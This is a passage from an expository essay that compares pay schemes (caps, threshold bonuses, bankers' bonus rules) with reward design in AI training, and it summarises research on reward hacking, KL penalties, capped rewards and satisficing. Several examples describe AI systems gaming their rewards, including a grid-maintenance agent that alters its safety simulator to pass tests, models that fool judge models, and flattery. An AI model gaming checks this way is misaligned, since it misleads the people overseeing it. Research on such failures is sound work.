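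How widely developers still use the penalty depends on what produces the score. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call it the most common solution when a reward model does the scoring, since reward models are most accurate on answers like those people judged. But the penalty slows training and may not improve results. In 2025, the developers of the language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards, such as maths problems where a program checks the answer against the correct one. Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping it is riskier when a reward model or another language model does the scoring.

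Ackermann and colleagues propose an alternative to the KL penalty, a term that steers training away from places where a small change in the system would change the score sharply. In one case, a small language model trained without this term learned to earn high marks from a judge model while its true performance collapsed, and adding the term prevented this. They report better results than with the KL penalty across their experiments. They concede that they have not shown whether the method avoids regions where the score is wrong over a wide range of behaviour but changes only slowly.

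### Goldilocks' Law

For every β, including those in the table, the trained help desk system is worth less to the firm than the untrained reference. Training shifts some work from A to B and C, but the share of D grows fast enough to outweigh the gain.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies the general case in which a system that knows its environment well maximizes a proxy reward, set by its designer, that depends only on outcomes. In one example, a program maintains the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the program loosens the limits that trigger them and then alters the simulator to keep passing the tests.

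Marklund and colleagues compare two baselines. A robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between these two outcomes.

Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about the designer's preferences the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

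bits ≥ (1/*a*) × [*V* log₂(*V*/ε) + (1 − *V*) log₂((1 − *V*)/(1 − ε))]

*V* is the safety threshold, on a scale where the best outcome is 1. The small number ε is the expected result of competently pursuing an arbitrary reward, plus half its standard deviation. The term in brackets reflects how hard it is to pick out one safe outcome. That outcome may be impossible in the actual environment, so the designer has to supply roughly 1/*a* alternatives, where *a* is the highest chance that a capable system could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face.

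The bound depends heavily on guesses about these quantities. With *V* = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the bracket comes to 2.3 bits. If *a* is one in a billion, the minimum is about 290 megabytes, which is small by the standards of AI training. If *a* is a million times smaller, the minimum is 290 terabytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest millions or billions of terabytes for a programming agent, but they start from the terabytes it might take to describe one outcome completely. Picking out some safe outcome takes far less information unless safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

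The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome does not help predict the value of another. People's preferences do not work this way, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. An extended version sorts outcomes into groups and lets the system generalize perfectly within each group but not at all between groups. Both versions assume that the designer's preferences are independent of what the environment makes possible. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether the danger extends to systems that, like most language models, are trained for a limited time and then deployed without further learning. Such a system is not explicitly maximizing anything when people use it.

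Their more encouraging theorem concerns limited capability. They penalize departures from a set of harmless policies with the same KL penalty, where 1/β is the pressure to optimize. They prove that, however little information the designer can supply, some proxy and some level of pressure do better than the harmless policies alone. They call this Goldilocks' Law, since the right amount of pressure helps, while none gains nothing and too much is catastrophic.

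The law guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but the firm's current proxy may not be one. At the help desk, the ticket count fails at every level of pressure. Suppose an automatic check now removes most of the tickets closed unread from the count, so that D scores 50 instead of 500. A pure maximizer would still choose D. With β = 30, the expected value is 25.3, slightly above the 25.0 of the untrained reference. It falls to 22.1 at β = 10 and to −9.6 at β = 5. There is now a useful range of β, but the gain is small, and a manager who could see only ticket counts could not find that range.

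Marklund and colleagues find it more promising to let the designer keep correcting the objective while watching the system act. This resembles Simon's employment contract, in which the employer does not have to decide everything at the start.

### Goals that a system has partly internalized

A conscientious employee looks after the parts of her job that nobody measures. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, allow for something similar in AI systems. They adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a worker with several tasks. A system divides limited effort among several qualities of its output, such as accuracy and clarity, and its evaluators measure only some of them. It acts as if each quality had this weight:

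- measured quality: λ*r* + (1 − λ)*v*
- unmeasured quality: (1 − λ)*v*

Here *v* is the quality's value to the principal and *r* is the reward for it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, describes how far the evaluation drives the system's behaviour, and 1 − λ is the part that follows the principal's own goals. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing a system's behaviour with and without evaluation.

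In an invented example, a system has ten hours to spend on two equally valuable qualities, and each quality equals the square root of the hours spent on it. The evaluators measure only one of them, and *v* and *r* are both 1. The best plan is five hours on each, for a total quality of 4.47. At λ = 0.5, the system spends eight hours on the measured quality and two on the other, and the total is 4.24. At λ = 0.9, it spends nearly all its time on the measured quality, and the total falls to 3.46.

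Weakening the reward helps here because the internalized goals act as a second term. At λ = 0.5, cutting *r* to 0.1 brings the split back to about 5.5 and 4.5 hours. At *r* = 0, which is equivalent to a flat wage, the system divides its time perfectly.

Wang and Huang's axioms do not establish their claim that distortion is inevitable, even if, as they say, no alignment researcher should be able to deny those axioms. The important axiom is that evaluation reduces many qualities to fewer numbers. A single score equal to the principal's true objective would satisfy this axiom without causing distortion, because one number is enough to rank actions correctly. In the help desk example, the column of values to the firm is such a score, and a machine that maximized it would choose C.

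The proof also relies on the assumptions that evaluators reward some qualities and ignore others entirely, and that every reward is above zero. These assumptions reasonably describe most real evaluations, but they are claims about what evaluators manage to measure, so distortion is likely rather than logically unavoidable.

Wang and Huang also argue that distortion grows as developers give a system more tools, because every pair of tools can interact in a way that needs checking. If all pairs matter, ten tools create 55 qualities to check and a hundred create 5,050. With ten checks per tool, evaluators could cover everything for ten tools but only about a fifth for a hundred.

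However, low coverage does not always mean severe distortion. Consider a version of the square-root example with many equally valuable qualities, where λ = 0.5 and *r* = 1 for each measured one. The loss of total quality is about 6% when evaluators cover a third of the qualities, but only 0.5% when they cover a hundredth, because internalized goals then guide nearly all the effort. The loss grows as coverage falls only if the total reward stays the same and is divided among fewer measures. In that case, the loss is about 45% of the achievable total when evaluators cover a tenth of the qualities. The severity of the distortion therefore depends on incentive power, meaning how much reward is attached to each measure.

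The model is more useful for finding weak points. An employer can rarely tell exactly how each part of a worker's effort affects a score, but developers can often calculate this for a reward model. Wang and Huang propose comparing the result with experts' estimates of what each quality is worth. If people who compare answers tend to prefer pleasing ones to uncomfortable but correct ones, the comparison would let developers predict flattery before deploying the system. Wang and Huang leave experimental tests to future work.

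### Filling the gaps

People can accept incomplete contracts because implied terms protect both sides. The box carrier in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example knows that she must not break the vase, and that nobody would expect her to finish the job if the owner locked her out.

The right way to fill a gap depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody may care about the vase, though the patients may care very much if they regard it as sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore doubt that a general instruction to disturb the surroundings as little as possible would be enough. The KL penalty has a similar weakness because it penalizes unusual behavior, which is not always wrong.

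One remedy in contract theory is to sell the firm to the agent, so that she receives all its earnings and bears all its losses. The equivalent for an AI system is a much broader reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system for tagging photographs on a social network might also be rewarded for the network's size and advertising revenue, and lose reward for bad publicity. Labelling black people as gorillas, as Google's system notoriously did, would then have lowered the system's reward. But a broader reward is still a proxy, and the system could raise each added measure in ways its designers did not intend.

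They expect any robust solution to draw on norms from outside the reward for a particular task. They consider programming a community's values into a machine as impossible as writing a complete contract, so they suggest that the system learn to predict which actions people would condemn and count such a prediction as a loss. They think damages and a ruined reputation are hard to apply to a machine, but that this loss could serve the function that guilt serves in people.

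At the help desk, such a loss could work better than it does in a person. Suppose the machine subtracts 300 for D, as the human worker does, but nothing for the other actions, because they do not tire it. It then chooses C whenever *b* is above zero and below about 0.65, although no linear contract could get C from the human. But this range depends on the size of the loss. If the machine sets the loss at 200, it switches to D once *b* passes 0.43. If it fails to recognise D as wrong, it chooses D at any positive *b*.

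Explicit rules may not be safer than a prediction. LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, argue that a maximizer under rules tends to end up at the edge of what the rules permit. They reason that if a company that already maximizes its profit could earn more without some law, it is at the edge of what that law allows. Companies' lobbying against regulation suggests that this is common. A small mistake in the rules can then lead to real harm. If the help desk banned closing tickets unread, a machine might open each one for a fraction of a second before closing it.

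LaCroix and Bengio prefer norms that a system learns implicitly, because deep learning has succeeded at tasks like translation that nobody could reduce to a short list of rules. This is a good reason to expect learned norms to fit ordinary cases better than explicit rules, but a weaker reason to expect them to withstand a maximizer, since reward models are also learned from human judgements and systems learn to exploit their errors.

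Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, explicitly compares Claude to an employee. It asks Claude to treat instructions from a business that uses it much as an employee would treat those from a fairly trusted employer, and to follow reasonable ones even when no reason is given. This is close to Simon's range of acceptable orders. Anthropic concedes that Claude is not paid, cannot quit as a person can and has not consented as an employee does. It says it uses the comparison to set a standard of conduct, and that the usual justification for that standard, a contract with compensation, does not apply.

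A human employee who met that standard would have a salary and a career to protect. Claude has neither, so its good conduct has to come mainly from dispositions formed in training, which correspond to the motive that Akerlof and Kranton added. Marklund and colleagues treat a constitution as another way to specify a proxy reward, and on their account it would be no safer than the others if a sufficiently capable system maximized it.

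## Capped bonuses and capped rewards

Scaling down the help desk machine's reward doesn't change how it ranks its actions, but capping the reward does. Under capped pay of *w* + *b* min(*s*, *c*), an action that pushes the score *s* far beyond the cap *c* earns no more than one that just reaches it. The same is true of a machine's capped reward, and no other feature of a pay schedule carries over to machines so directly.

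### The help desk with a cap

Suppose the firm pays 1 for each ticket closed, up to 40 a day.

| Action | Tickets closed | Capped pay or reward | Human: pay minus personal cost | Machine: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: careful | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B: brisk | 30 | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| C: expert | 40 | 40 | **28** | **40** |
| D: closes tickets unread | 500 | 40 | −260 | **40** |

The human worker picks C, for a surplus of 28, compared with 25 under the best linear contract. With a cap, the firm can pay enough for C without also paying for the other 460 tickets.

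The cap also makes the firm less dependent on the worker's scruples. D now pays him the same as C, so he avoids D as long as it costs him more than 12, which is what C costs him.

The machine has no personal costs, so it is indifferent between C and D. The level of the cap therefore matters much more for the machine than for the worker.

| Cap | Human's choice | Surplus with the human | Machine's highest-scoring actions |
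|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A | 20 | A, B, C and D tie |
| 30 | B | 25 | B, C and D tie |
| 40 | C | 28 | C and D tie |
| 60 | C | 28 | D |
| 400 | D | −1,300 | D |

The firm can set the cap anywhere between 37 and 328 and still get C from a human, but a cap of 41 is already too high for the machine. If the cap exceeds the best score that honest work can reach, cheating becomes the only way to earn the last part of the reward.

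Past records can help a manager find that level, since nobody at this desk has honestly closed more than 40 tickets. But a machine might do better than any of the staff. If it could close 80 tickets properly, a cap of 40 would give it no reason to try. It still makes sense to guess low, because a cap that is too low loses some good work, while one that is too high means all 500 tickets are again closed unread.

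### What a cap leaves open

All actions that reach the cap earn the same reward, so the machine has no reason to prefer one over another. If it tosses a coin between C and D, the firm's expected value is (40 − 1,000)/2 = −480. The human's choice was safe only because his personal costs broke the tie.

A machine needs another way to break the tie, and one candidate is a KL penalty for departing from the habits of human staff. With ticket counts as the score and no cap, that penalty left the firm worse off than no training at every weight β. The next table shows the results with a cap added. Each cell gives the chance of D, then the expected value to the firm, which is 25.0 before training.

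| Penalty weight β | No cap | Cap of 40 | Cap of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.3%, −78.9 | 0.11%, 25.3 | 0.14%, 25.0 |
| 50 | 92.9%, −926.6 | 0.13%, 25.6 | 0.20%, 24.9 |
| 10 | over 99.9%, −1,000 | 0.32%, 27.7 | 2.3%, 7.3 |
| 5 | over 99.9%, −1,000 | 0.61%, 29.2 | 25.2%, −225.1 |

With the cap at 40, C and D earn the same reward, so training leaves their probabilities in the same 99 to 1 ratio as among the staff. As the designer lowers β, the expected value rises towards 29.6, but the chance of D never exceeds 1%. With the cap at 60, D earns slightly more reward than C, and strong enough training makes D much more likely than C.

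The combination works here because D was rare to begin with. If the staff had closed tickets unread as often as they did expert work, the penalty would have kept the two equally common, and strong training would have brought the firm close to the coin toss.

A cap does not help if cheating is the easiest way to reach it. Suppose the designer wants to save computing time and subtracts a small amount from the machine's reward for every ticket it reads. C involves reading 40 tickets and D involves reading none, so the machine now picks D at any cap. The same can happen with people. A worker who barely minds closing tickets unread, and counts doing so as a loss of 5, gets 35 from D and 28 from C.

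The cap does at least remove the worker's reason to cheat on a large scale, because he can get the full bonus by closing 40 tickets unread. If the harm is proportional to the number of tickets closed this way, the firm loses 80 instead of 1,000.

A cap on pay for each period does not limit the total. With a cap of 40 a day, a worker can earn 10,000 over 250 working days. If each ticket pays 1, a worker who closes 500 in one day and can spread them over the following days' reports collects the maximum for twelve days and half of it on the thirteenth. An AI whose objective is the sum of its capped daily rewards has the same reason to carry a surplus forward. It may also try to make each day's reward more certain, which bears on whether it would seek power.

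### Saving profit for next year

Executives can carry profit forward in much this way. Healy (1984), in *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions*, wrote out the usual formula for the pool of money from which a company pays its bonuses:

pool = *p* × min(*U*, max(*E* − *L*, 0))

*E* is the year's profit, *L* is a floor that profit must exceed, *U* is the most profit above the floor that can count toward the bonus pool, and *p* is the percentage of that counted profit that goes into the pool. At Gulf Oil in 1980, for example, the pool was 6% of profit above a floor of 6% of capital, but no more than a tenth of the dividends the company paid. A cap only loosely constrains an agent who can move it, and Healy remarks in a footnote that this kind of ceiling gives managers who reach it a reason to raise it by paying higher dividends.

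Managers have some control over *E* through accruals, the difference between reported profit and the cash that operations bring in. They can delay a delivery past the end of the year or choose how to spread the cost of a machine over its life. Healy assumed that these choices only move profit between years. A manager whose profit is already above the ceiling then loses nothing by moving the excess into next year. If his profit is between the floor and the ceiling, he should move profit from next year into this one. If he has no chance of reaching the floor, he may as well report even less this year and save the profit for the next.

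Healy collected the bonus terms of 94 large American industrial companies, covering 1,527 company-years between 1930 and 1980. In 447 of those company-years, the bonus plan had a ceiling. He sorted the company-years into ten groups with similar cash flow and compared plans with and without a ceiling within each group. In nine of the ten groups, accruals were lower when the ceiling was binding than in the matching years without a ceiling. When a plan had a ceiling but profit was below it, accruals were higher than in the matching years, also in nine of the ten groups.

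The matching was necessary because profit is cash flow plus accruals. A sudden rise in demand reduces inventory, which raises cash and lowers accruals without anyone planning it, and Healy could have mistaken this for manipulation in his first tests. The matched comparison removes the problem only if such changes are equally common under both kinds of plan. Healy also found that formal changes in accounting method did not follow the predicted pattern. He thought managers might prefer to adjust accruals because those adjustments are easier to reverse.

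Economists have argued about Healy's 1985 journal version ever since. Ma and Olson review the dispute in an unpublished 2026 draft, *Reexamining and Refining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management*. In 1995, Holthausen, Larcker and Sloan reproduced only some of Healy's findings, and Gaver, Gaver and Austin found that managers smoothed profits instead of making bad years look worse.

Ma and Olson used tax expense to get a cleaner measure. In the third quarter, an American company must report its best estimate of its tax rate for the whole year. If the rate changes in the fourth quarter, the managers may have adjusted it to move profit up or down. Ma and Olson compared profit under the earlier rate with the terms of the chief executive's bonus to estimate whether profit would have been below the bonus floor or above the ceiling without the adjustment. They found that companies below the floor pushed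 profit down further, as Healy predicted, but found no sign that companies above the ceiling hid profit.

They attribute behaviour above the ceiling mainly to shares and share options, which give a chief executive a reason to report high profits even after his bonus has stopped rising. Healy had left out years in which a company also ran a long-term plan tied to profit, so his data contained fewer rewards of that kind to offset the effect of the cap. The newer result comes from a small sample, and tax is only one of several places where a company can hide profit. It is too early to call Healy's finding on ceilings refuted, but it is less secure than the finding on floors.

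### The cap on bankers' bonuses

In April 2013, the European Parliament voted to limit bankers' bonuses, which many people blamed for the risks that banks had taken before the financial crisis. A bonus could no longer exceed 100% of fixed pay, or 200% if the shareholders agreed. Personnel Today, a trade magazine, points out that the rule limited the ratio of bonus to fixed pay, not the amount of the bonus. A bank could therefore allow larger bonuses by raising salaries.

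Suppose a banker has a salary of €1 million and a bonus of up to €3 million, and expects to earn half the maximum bonus. His bank could comply by raising the salary to €1.25 million and lowering the maximum bonus to €2.5 million. His expected pay stays at €2.5 million. The main difference is that he now earns €250,000 more in a year with no bonus.

Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2018), in *Effectiveness and (In)Efficiencies of Compensation Regulation*, examined the EU bonus cap using the contracts of executives at 45 large banks in 14 EU countries from 2010 to 2016. IWH's *Study on Europe's top bankers* puts the number of board members at 130. Some contracts already complied with the cap, so the study compares those executives with the ones whose contracts had to change. Banks raised fixed pay and lowered the maximum bonus for the executives whose contracts had to change, and their expected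 pay stayed about the same. More of these executives left, but the increase came from chief executives at banks that were doing badly.

In the working paper, several measures of risk rose at the affected banks, including the risk of their loans and the sensitivity of their shares to the market. Colonnello and colleagues suggest that a higher salary acts as insurance, so a cautious executive can tolerate more risk. In the published version, *Compensation Regulation in Banking* (2023), Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner are more restrained, reporting no reduction in risk and calling the evidence only suggestive. The banks that had to change their contracts already differed from the others, and other reforms were introduced at the same time.

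This is weak evidence against caps in general, since the rule barely weakened the incentives. Banks kept the same performance measures, and Colonnello and colleagues found no significant change in how closely pay followed results. They also cite a laboratory experiment by Harris, Mercieca and colleagues (2018), in which a bonus cap was very effective at limiting risk, but only if the bonus did not depend on reaching a performance target. Bankers' bonuses usually depend on one. Someone who gets nothing unless he reaches a target has a reason to gamble when he is short of it, even if his bonus is capped.

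Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) removed the rule from 31 October 2023. It had applied there since 2014, according to the law firm Freshfields. In the FCA's *PS23/15* (2023), the regulators listed the growth of fixed pay as one of the rule's unintended consequences. Regulators can require a bank to adjust a bonus for later losses and misconduct far more easily than a salary, so shifting pay from bonuses to salaries left less of it open to adjustment. The PRA also added guidance on what banks should consider when they set the ratio of bonuses to fixed pay themselves.

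### Saturating rewards in language-model training

Developers of language models can cap the reward directly, with no salary to adjust around it. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* with Gemma2-2B, a small language model. They trained it on about 33,000 examples to score highly on a reward model. They then measured how often a larger model rated the trained model's answers above those it had given before reinforcement learning.

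Without a cap on the reward, the model's scores kept rising while its answers got worse. By the end of training, it won 0.1% of comparisons on a length-corrected benchmark. When a user asked for introductory slides about computer chips in aerospace, it replied with a meaningless stream of technical and poetic words.

Fu and colleagues then replaced the reward *r* with min(*r*, 5), which is the formula for capped pay with a slope of 1. The cap reduced the reward hacking substantially, and lower caps helped more. Raising the weight of the KL penalty tenfold had a similar effect.

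Most work in this area uses a smooth ceiling, where each further point of score adds less reward than the last. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives one by defining the reward as the logarithm of the probability that an answer is good. If *x* is the answer's score minus the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, this becomes ln σ(*x*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Moving *x* from 0 to 1 adds 0.38 to the reward, while moving it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.01. Far below the reference, each extra point of score adds almost a full point of reward, so the system gains most by improving its bad answers.

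Fu and colleagues propose the simpler σ(*x*), which they call Preference as Reward, or PAR. It equals the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the answer over the reference. The curve is steepest at *x* = 0, where training starts, and almost flat by *x* = 5. The table compares results for PAR and other ways of transforming the reward after one pass through the training data. The last column is a quality score out of 10 from a second benchmark.

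| Reward used in training | Limits on the reward | Wins against the starting model | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 50% | 4.56 |
| Unlimited | none | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running average | both limits move with the average | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | ceiling, no floor | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Rescaled between the lowest and highest score so far | 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 4.88 |
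| PAR | 0 and 1 | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The clipped reward performed as badly as a reward with no limit, probably because its ceiling rises as training raises the average score, much as a banker's maximum bonus rises with his salary. A slightly higher reward is therefore always available. The rescaled reward did well at first, but its win rate fell during a second pass through the data, while PAR's stayed high. Rescaling keeps the reward between 0 and 1 but never makes it flat, so the highest-scoring answer always gets the highest reward.

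### The bound or the slope

Bounding the reward was not enough by itself. Fu and colleagues also tried a sigmoid of the raw score, without subtracting the reference. It stays between 0 and 1, as PAR does, but performed much worse. In another test, they made the sigmoid steeper and shifted it three points to the right. The system learned slowly at first and began reward hacking later, although the reward was still capped at 1.

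The difference comes from the slopes. At three points above the reference, the shifted curve has a slope of 0.75 and PAR has a slope of about 0.05, so the shifted version rewards further gains about 17 times as strongly. The reward model is also least reliable in this range. Fu and colleagues found that its estimated preferences matched the judge's verdicts fairly well up to about 0.8, which PAR reaches 1.4 points above the reference, but poorly beyond that. The help desk has the same problem with a cap of 60, because only cheating can earn the last 20 points.

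The bound can still improve training in another way, even where nobody is gaming the score. The training algorithm in these tests uses a critic, a second network that learns to predict how much reward an answer will earn. Very large rewards are hard to predict, and bad predictions cause erratic changes in the main system. Fu and colleagues proved that PAR limits how much the total reward can vary, and in their runs the critic's errors were smaller and steadier.

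Fu and colleagues also tested PAR with GRPO, an algorithm without a critic, and it made less difference. With the language model Llama3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 without PAR and ended near 0.62 with it. With Qwen3-4B, the unlimited reward did slightly better than PAR, at 0.84 against 0.81. They think the weaker effect supports their view that much of PAR's benefit comes from a stable critic.

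GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Five answers with rewards between 0.990 and 0.995 therefore change the system almost as much as five with the same pattern spread between 0.2 and 0.7, with a slight difference due to a tiny constant in the formula. Within each group, the division largely undoes the effect of a smooth ceiling on rewards, but it can't undo a hard cap that all the answers have reached, because their rewards are then equal.

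Across these tests, the flattened slope did the most to discourage reward hacking, and the bound helped mainly by steadying the critic. The tests give little evidence that capped training produces better systems than careful training without a cap. PAR did little to improve the best version reached during a run. It mostly kept the system good for longer, which gave developers more time to stop training. All the tests used conversations. A method that learns directly from people's choices between answers, with no separate reward model, often did as well or better.

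Developers can also limit how far a system may move in search of a higher score, without changing the score itself. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) tests this in an exact calculation with five possible outputs, whose true reward averages 0.31 at the start. With one flawed proxy, unrestricted optimization raises the true reward to about 0.67 before it falls to 0.40, while a restricted search ends at 0.60. With another proxy, whose error lies close to the starting point, the restricted search ends at 0.04. Restricting the search gives little protection if the bad option is close to the starting point, as it would be at a help desk where staff often closed tickets unread.

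A stricter design removes the reward above the ceiling. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) studies instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit. A system can satisfy the checker with a useless answer, so the researchers added a bonus for answers whose likelihood, measured against a reference, falls between a lower and an upper bound. When they removed the lower bound, the share of satisfied constraints rose from 22% to 43%, but quality fell from 3.98 to 2.16. When they removed the upper bound, quality fell to 3.51 and the answers grew by 295 units of length to 780, as the system learned to inflate their likelihood. Of these versions, only the one with both bounds improved on the starting model in both constraint satisfaction and quality.

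If the help desk machine received a reward of 1 per closed ticket up to 40, but nothing for a day with more than 40, it would prefer C, which would earn 40, to D, which would earn zero. But it could still close exactly 40 tickets without reading them, and the ticket count would be the same as on an expert's best day.

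## Threshold bonuses and satisficing agents

A threshold bonus pays nothing until a worker reaches a target, then pays in full. With a target of 30 tickets, the worker earns the entire bonus on the 30th. Its usual AI counterpart is the satisficer, but the two are less alike than they seem because people use "satisficing" for three different ways of choosing.

### Three meanings of satisficing

Simon introduced satisficing in papers of 1955 and 1956 to describe how people choose when they cannot examine every option or work out all the consequences. Someone selling a house, for example, may settle on an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it. Li, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Quantifying Bounded Rationality*, quote his remark that a player "needs only to look for a 'good' move". The order in which options turn up can affect the choice, because the search stops at the first good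 one. Simon also expected people to raise their standard when good options were easy to find and to lower it when they were not.

Other writers use "satisficer" to mean an agent whose utility function has a single step. Utility is a number that expresses how much an agent wants an outcome, and here it is 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 if it does not. The agent picks the action most likely to reach the threshold, so it is still a maximizer, but it maximizes a probability rather than the score.

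The satisficer of AI research accepts any action whose expected score reaches the level, without ranking the acceptable ones against each other.

The three can differ once results are uncertain. Suppose the help desk has a target of 30 tickets and three possible plans for the day, again with invented numbers.

| Plan | Tickets closed | Expected tickets | Chance of at least 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: try an untested script | 70 or 0, equally likely | 35 | 50% |
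| Q: share the queue with a new colleague | 40 (80%) or 5 (20%) | 33 | 80% |
| R: follow the usual routine | 30 (90%) or 0 (10%) | 27 | 90% |

A searcher who judges plans by their expected score takes whichever of P and Q he thinks of first and looks no further. An agent with a step function picks R, the plan most likely to meet the target. An agent that accepts any expected score of 30 or more rejects R and has no preference between P and Q.

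A worker on a threshold bonus who minds neither effort nor risk would also pick R, because his expected bonus is the lump sum multiplied by his chance of getting it. The threshold bonus is therefore most like the step function, though people often compare it to the satisficer that uses expected scores.

Li and colleagues treat the step function as the mathematical form of Simon's idea. They allow the step to be approximate, so utility must be within ε of 0 below the level and within ε of 1 above it. Using Lean 4, a proof checker, they show that such a function has only one possible level if ε is below ½. If it had two, its value at a point between them would have to be within ε of both 0 and 1.

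They then rank options by the chance of exceeding the level, plus a constant. This ranking can be wrong when the step is blurred, because the true expected utility may differ from that chance by up to ε in either direction. With ε at 0.1, a blurred step could favour either Q or R. The formal version also leaves out the search, whose difficulty was Simon's reason for thinking that people settle for less than the best.

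### A bonus of 10 for 30 tickets

At the help desk the results are certain, so the same actions qualify under a step function and an expected-score rule. Suppose the firm pays a bonus of 10 on any day with at least 30 closed tickets.

| Action | Tickets closed | Human: bonus minus personal cost | Machine: reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: careful | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| B: brisk | 30 | **5** | **10** |
| C: expert | 40 | −2 | **10** |
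| D: closes tickets unread | 500 | −290 | **10** |

The human worker picks B because handling 40 tickets takes more effort than handling 30 and earns him no more. The surplus is 25, the most that a linear contract can achieve. But linear pay produced B only within a narrow range of *b*, whereas any bonus above 5 produces it here. Raising the bonus makes B, C and D more attractive by the same amount, so it never gives the worker a reason to switch from B to D. The firm could increase the surplus to 28 by moving the target to 40 and paying any bonus above 12, which would lead the worker to pick C.

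If the firm sets the target at 41, no honest action reaches it. A human then goes back to working carefully unless the bonus is above 300, but the machine picks D for any bonus.

As under a cap, the machine is indifferent between the actions that meet the target, which are B, C and D when the target is 30. Its behaviour is undefined until somebody adds a rule for choosing among them, and then depends almost entirely on that rule.

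| Rule for choosing among acceptable actions | Choice | Expected value to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | D | −1,000 |
| Least computing time | D | −1,000 |
| Equal chances | B, C or D | −310 |
| Score closest to the level | B | 30 |
| First acceptable action, searching from A to D | B | 30 |
| First acceptable action, searching from D to A | D | −1,000 |

Aiming for the score closest to the level works here only because the table includes no option to close exactly 30 tickets without reading them.

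### Holding results back and gambling

The human worker's good behaviour also depends on whether he can delay reporting his results. Suppose he can, and that he closes 60 tickets by working carefully for three days. If he reports none on the first day and 30 on each of the next two, he collects two bonuses, or 20 in all, at no personal cost. Working briskly for three days would have earned him 30 in bonuses at a personal cost of 15, a net gain of only 15. So he works carefully, and the firm pays 20 in bonuses for work it could have had for a flat wage.

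Under linear pay, which Jensen recommended in 2003, he would gain nothing by moving tickets between days. This is the main advantage of linear pay. At this desk, however, no linear contract produces C, while a threshold bonus can. Jensen's advice is therefore most convincing where people can easily shift or invent results, and less so where the employer sees the work as it happens.

A threshold also affects how much risk people take. Suppose the worker has closed 24 tickets by late in the day. If he works steadily, he will close 4 more and finish at 28, with no bonus. He could instead try something with a 40% chance of closing 8 more and a 60% chance of closing none. The riskier option lowers the expected number of extra tickets from 4 to 3.2 but raises his expected bonus from 0 to 4, so he takes it.

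The same bonus can make him too cautious. If he has closed 26 tickets and steady work will bring him to exactly 30, he will refuse a plan with a 90% chance of closing 20 more and a 10% chance of closing none. The plan would add 18 tickets on average, compared with 4 from steady work, but his expected bonus would fall from 10 to 9.

Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2020), in *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, consider an agent who can make his output riskier at no cost and without changing its average. At the help desk, such a worker could turn a careful day's 20 tickets into a two-in-three chance of 30 and a one-in-three chance of none. His expected bonus would then be about 6.7, more than the 5 he would gain from working briskly.

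The worker who held tickets back got the same amount per day, with certainty, by turning in either zero or 30 tickets on each of three days. Anyone who can gamble freely can turn an average of *m* tickets, for any *m* up to 30, into an *m*/30 chance of earning the bonus, so his expected bonus is *m*/3. The threshold bonus therefore works like linear pay of a third per ticket, capped at 30 tickets, and a third per ticket is too little to make brisk work worthwhile.

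Barron and his co-authors conclude that the principal should avoid any part of the pay schedule where extra output becomes more valuable to the agent as output rises. If the agent is indifferent to risk and his pay cannot fall below some minimum, a linear schedule is best. A cap alone gives him no reason to gamble, because it makes extra output less valuable to him as output rises. That may be why a target undid the effect of the cap in the experiment by Harris, Mercieca and colleagues.

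### Recruiters and salespeople

In *Do Incentives Matter?*, Asch (1990) used data from April to August 1986 to study how US Navy recruiters in the Chicago area responded to a plan that combined piece rates, quotas, prizes and minimum standards. Recruiters generally enlisted more people as they neared the date when they could qualify for a prize, but those with a strong past record, who were more likely to win, enlisted fewer. Recruiters enlisted markedly fewer people immediately after winning.

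The drop after a prize would be expected from someone like the help desk worker, who stops when more effort earns nothing more. The rise beforehand may have come from recruiters putting off hard work until it counted, or from lining up recruits early and signing them late, as the worker did with his tickets. Putting off work wastes time that the Navy paid for, while signing recruits late mostly changes dates. Because the plan mixed several kinds of incentive, the study cannot show how much of the pattern came from the threshold alone.

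Asch concluded in her RAND report, *Navy Recruiter Productivity and the Freeman Plan* (1990), that the recruiters' behaviour was consistent with the plan's incentives but perhaps not with the Navy's goals. She suggested widening the gap between the points for high-quality and low-quality recruits, and shortening the cycle so that recruiters would have less time to coast.

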